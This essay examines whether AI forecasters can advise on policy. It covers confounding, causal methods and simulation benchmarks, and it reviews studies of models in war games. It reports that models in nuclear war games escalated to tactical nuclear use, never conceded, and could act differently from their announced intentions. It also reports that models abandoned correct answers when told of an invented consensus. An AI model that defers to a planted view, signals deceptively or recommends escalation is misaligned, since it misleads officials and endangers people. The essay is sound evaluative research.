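| Situation | Sanctions | Cases | Wars | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Yes | 900 | 315 | 35% |
| Crisis | No | 100 | 40 | 40% |
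| Calm | Yes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Calm | No | 900 | 90 | 10% |

Sanctions lower the risk of war by five percentage points in both crises and calm periods. But war follows 320 of the 1,000 cases with sanctions and 130 of the 1,000 without, so sanctions seem to raise the risk from 13% to 32%. This happens because governments mostly impose sanctions when war is already likely, just as mediators go where the danger is greatest.

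A forecaster who knows only whether sanctions are in force should forecast 32% if they are and 13% if they aren't. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score of 0.165 is better than the 0.174 from always forecasting the overall rate of 22.5%. They are useful to an investor who has just heard that sanctions are in force, but misleading to a minister deciding whether to impose them.

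Forecasters who know much more can also give bad advice with little effect on their scores. Suppose a forecaster knows whether each situation is a crisis, and her forecasts are right in the usual cases, which are crises with sanctions (35%) and calm periods without them (10%). Sanctions actually lower the risk by five points, but she believes they raise it by five. She therefore gives 30% for a crisis without sanctions, when the true risk is 40%, and 15% for a calm period with them, when the true risk is 5%. These unusual cases are only a tenth of the total, so her ten-point errors raise her Brier score by just 0.001. It would take more than 2,000 cases to reliably distinguish her from a forecaster who knows that sanctions help.

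In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander imagines the Democrats asking an AI whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to win the presidency if nominated. The AI might reason that the party would choose Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans anyway. It might therefore give her a 90% chance and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would do better under any given economic conditions.

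### Measuring what a decision does

If records show which situations were crises, the sanctions problem has a simple solution. Take the risk in each type of situation and weight it by how common that type is:

risk with sanctions = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5% = 20%

risk without sanctions = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports researchers' suggestion that AI forecasters could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, too many to ask people about but easy for a program to handle. At least one company tries something similar, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

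More combinations don't help if an important variable is missing. Governments often act on intelligence that nobody else has, so two situations that look alike to a forecaster may have looked different to the officials who chose sanctions in only one. Including the wrong variable can also hide a real effect. If sanctions work by making a country withdraw its troops, comparing only situations that ended up with the same number of troops at the border will make sanctions seem useless.

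Randomising the decision avoids both problems, because sanctions are then no more likely in a crisis than at any other time. But detecting a fall in risk from 25% to 20% would take about 1,090 cases with sanctions and as many without, and few governments would impose sanctions by lottery. Randomisation is much more practical for small, frequent decisions, such as which reminder to send to people who are late with their taxes.

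Researchers can sometimes find cases where a decision was close to random. Suppose a law automatically imposes sanctions on any country whose human-rights score falls below 40. Countries that score 39 and 41 are probably very similar, so any later difference between them is likely due to the sanctions. The estimate may not apply to countries far from the threshold, but it doesn't depend on knowing every reason for the officials' decisions.

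### Language models on policies that economists have studied

Economists have used such methods to measure the effects of many policies, so researchers can test whether language models correctly identify the direction of those effects. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 cases from published research, asking each question ten times with each of five prompts. The models were right 79.6% of the time.

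That average is misleading. Fourteen of the questions were yes-or-no, and the models got 98.7% of those right. But the correct answer to at least 13 of the 14 was no, so always answering no would have scored at least 93%. The other 26 questions asked whether a policy raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. The models got 69.3% of those right, against 33% for guessing. GPT-5.2 got 94% and the older GPT-4.1 got 52%.

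The prompt mattered about as much as the model. On the harder questions, accuracy was 72% with a plain question and 93% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell to 34%, about the level of guessing, when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect. This weakness is worrying in an adviser because officials often have a view before they ask for advice.

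The models made some errors consistently across repeated attempts. In one study, nurseries that began fining parents for late pickup found that more parents came late, apparently because the fine felt like a price. The models got this right only 39% of the time, although the study is among the most widely cited in behavioural economics. Because their training data could have included such well-known results, the test probably overstates how well the models would judge a new policy.

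### Replaying a simulated world

When a government decides whether to impose sanctions, nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. In a simulation, researchers can return to the same moment and try both. In 2017, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, proposed scoring people's forecasts this way, using games of Civilization played by computers.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 24 language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran a simulation up to some point, gave the models a written report of its state, and then ran it forward up to 1,000 times with different random events. If a city had a major fire in 300 of 1,000 runs, they could score a forecast against the true probability of 30% rather than a single outcome.

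One test used the strategy game Freeciv, a free version of Civilization. The models forecast an event, were given one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast the event again. When the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction about 90% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their accuracy didn't improve. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and forecast from how often such events happened in other games. Most of the error was already in the models' first forecasts.

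Another test measured how well the models predicted the effect of an action. In a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, they predicted how many more people would catch the disease if a given share received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Their average error was about three times as large when the vaccine reached 25% of people as when it reached 90%.

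The epidemic's basic arithmetic suggests why. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection by 95%, so if each case would otherwise infect three others, vaccinating a share v of people reduces that to

3 × (1 − 0.95v)

At 90% coverage, this is about 0.4 and the epidemic soon dies out. At 25%, it is about 2.3, so the epidemic continues and its size depends on how fast it spreads and how many people are already immune. Most real policies have modest effects, which makes them harder to judge than policies with overwhelming effects.

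Models that did better at ordinary forecasting on ForecastBench also tended to do better on the vaccine questions, with a correlation of 0.45. But only 17 models were tested on both, and the margin of error runs from −0.14 to 0.88, so the data fit anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Alexander reports that language models did significantly worse on real conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement.

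Simulations also have simpler rules than the real world, and the rules of these simulations are public, so the models may have already learned them. Lee and colleagues suggest changing or hiding some of the rules, which would put the models in a position closer to that of a government in an unfamiliar crisis.

### Training on a simulated economy

Developers could also use simulators to train advisers. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal connect a small language model to six simulated economies in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026). The simulations are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, in which households and businesses form expectations about the future, so they partly address Lucas's criticism of older models.

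In each round, the language model sees the state of the economy and chooses a policy change, such as a cut in interest rates. The simulator computes the next quarter and gives a reward based on how close variables such as inflation and output are to their targets. The language model makes four decisions in a row, and training makes decisions that led to higher rewards more likely.

The tables for the main results still contain placeholders, so there is no evidence yet that the training works. But an early check showed that the choice of reward matters. Cutting interest rates in a simulated recession raised the economy's penalty from 216 to 248, so a model trained on that reward would learn to do nothing in a recession. The penalty may have risen because the benefits of the cut would have come after the scoring period ended.

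The planned test in simulators left out of training will be the most informative part. A policy that works in only one simulator probably exploits that simulator's assumptions. Even success in all six would show only that the advice is good if the real economy resembles them. Dubey and colleagues say their system's answers are not recommendations for a real government.

### War games and simulated crises

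Crisis decisions rarely have a known right answer, so researchers have mostly compared language models with people, with one another, and with their own earlier answers. The first studies were discouraging. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models run invented countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but one model is too few to be sure.

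*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with expert players in a war game between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or chose the actions directly, a detail that shouldn't affect good advice.

Models' agreement with people remained limited in 2026. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that American university students had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, which is about what random choice among three to six options would give. The students weren't experts, so disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a fault. The study also compared each model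 with only one group of students per role, and two groups of students might have disagreed with each other nearly as often.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 8% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats rather than use.

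The models were also inconsistent, which an official who asks a question only once cannot detect. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On a third of those questions, at least two of the five answers differed from the most common one.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of recommending what it should do. A system that learned about countries from descriptions of their behaviour can easily confuse the two.

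Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found far more nuclear escalation when models played against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

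The models' predictions were fairly good. Claude's missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. But accurate forecasts of routine moves didn't protect it from the moves that mattered most. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where its escalation typically peaked at 175, but in games with a deadline it typically peaked at 900. In one of those, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and read GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

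Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the escalation. No people played the same game for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from a contest that someone had to win. The much lower rates in Jensen and colleagues' study suggest that the setting matters a lot. A government that asks a model isolated questions would therefore learn little about how it will advise in a long confrontation.

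### People who decide with AI forecasts

There seems to be no controlled trial comparing officials' policy decisions with and without AI forecasts. The nearest large study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, concerns judges deciding whether to jail defendants until trial. It estimated that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. One problem with the judges' decisions was that they treated "noise" as informative.

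This is a calculation of what better predictions could achieve, not a field trial, and it is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges who received the algorithm's advice might ignore it when it was right and follow it when it was wrong.

Little is public about how governments use AI forecasts. Jensen and colleagues say language models are entering defence and national-security work, and Payne says defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a model that summarises intelligence or drafts options can still influence a person's decision.

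*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving AI forecasters access to the code and research notes of leading AI companies. The forecasters would estimate the chance of disasters, such as a biological attack, if a company continued its work, and regulation would depend on their estimates.

The difficulty is that the events are rare. In a test by Lee and colleagues with a simulated city, the average true chance of a set of rare events was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If regulators acted whenever a forecast exceeded 5%, errors of this size would produce many false alarms. Regulators could correct for a consistent bias, but they would need a record of similar events to measure it.

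### Would cheap forecasts improve policy?

Alexander is optimistic. He paid $8 for a forecast of whether a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system read 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, but a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. At $8 a forecast, a ministry could get one for every clause of a bill, and an opposition party or a local newspaper could check the results.

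He also describes the main obstacle, which is that governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who forecasts for decision-makers, argues that making forecasts faster, cheaper and more accurate won't be enough to make them useful to decision-makers. This is plausible for forecasts that nobody asked for, but less convincing where officials already rely on predictions, as they do for floods and interest rates. There, a better forecast replaces a worse one without anyone changing how they work.

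The more basic doubt is whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to strategy over decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives two reasons why it may not. Forecasters can't practise on questions that take many years to resolve, and habits that work over months may fail over decades. For example, expecting things to change slowly is usually right about the next few weeks, but small changes add up over a long period.

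Progress in AI may already be a case of this. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise would be weak evidence, since 5% events do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

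Alexander's behaviour shows how hard it is to know when to trust such a forecast. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI that relied on cryptographic checks of data centres at 1% and 2.2%. His movement is working towards such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what the forecasters were likely to be good at. He may be right, since no similar treaty exists, but anyone could dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way. It is better to decide which questions a system can answer before seeing its answers.

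### What an adviser's record should show

A useful record would contain forecasts on the same kind of question and over the same horizon as the advice. The forecasts would be scored against a stated baseline, with rare events scored separately. The Metaculus tournaments show that bots can forecast events a few weeks or months away, which is relevant to a minister who wants to know if a parliament will pass a bill this session. The tournaments are much weaker evidence that bots can predict the effects of a ten-year industrial strategy.

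Skill at long-range forecasting is also hard to verify. Companies replace their best models several times a year, so no current model can have a live record of forecasts two years ahead. Developers can test the same method on past questions, though the model may already have seen the answers, or they can report how earlier versions did. They could also score forecasts of early signs, such as whether a factory opens on time.

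Recommendations need their own record, as the example of the forecaster who was wrong about sanctions shows. The adviser should write down its forecast for every option, including doing nothing, before anyone chooses. Usually only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. But if officials choose at random when they have no strong preference, the recommendations can also be tested.

Suppose a tax office has two reminder letters and tosses a coin to decide which one each late payer gets. The adviser has privately recommended a letter for each person, and the coin matches its recommendation about half the time. If 46% of people pay when their letter matches the recommendation and 40% pay when it doesn't, the adviser's recommendations seem to work. Confirming that difference would take about 2,100 people, which a tax office could reach in a week. The baseline would be sending everyone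 the letter that works better overall, because an adviser that always recommends that letter adds nothing once the office knows it is the better one.

No government will make 2,100 comparable decisions about sanctions, but an adviser on sanctions can still offer its record on smaller decisions, its forecasts of what would happen under each option, and reasons that people who know the country can check.
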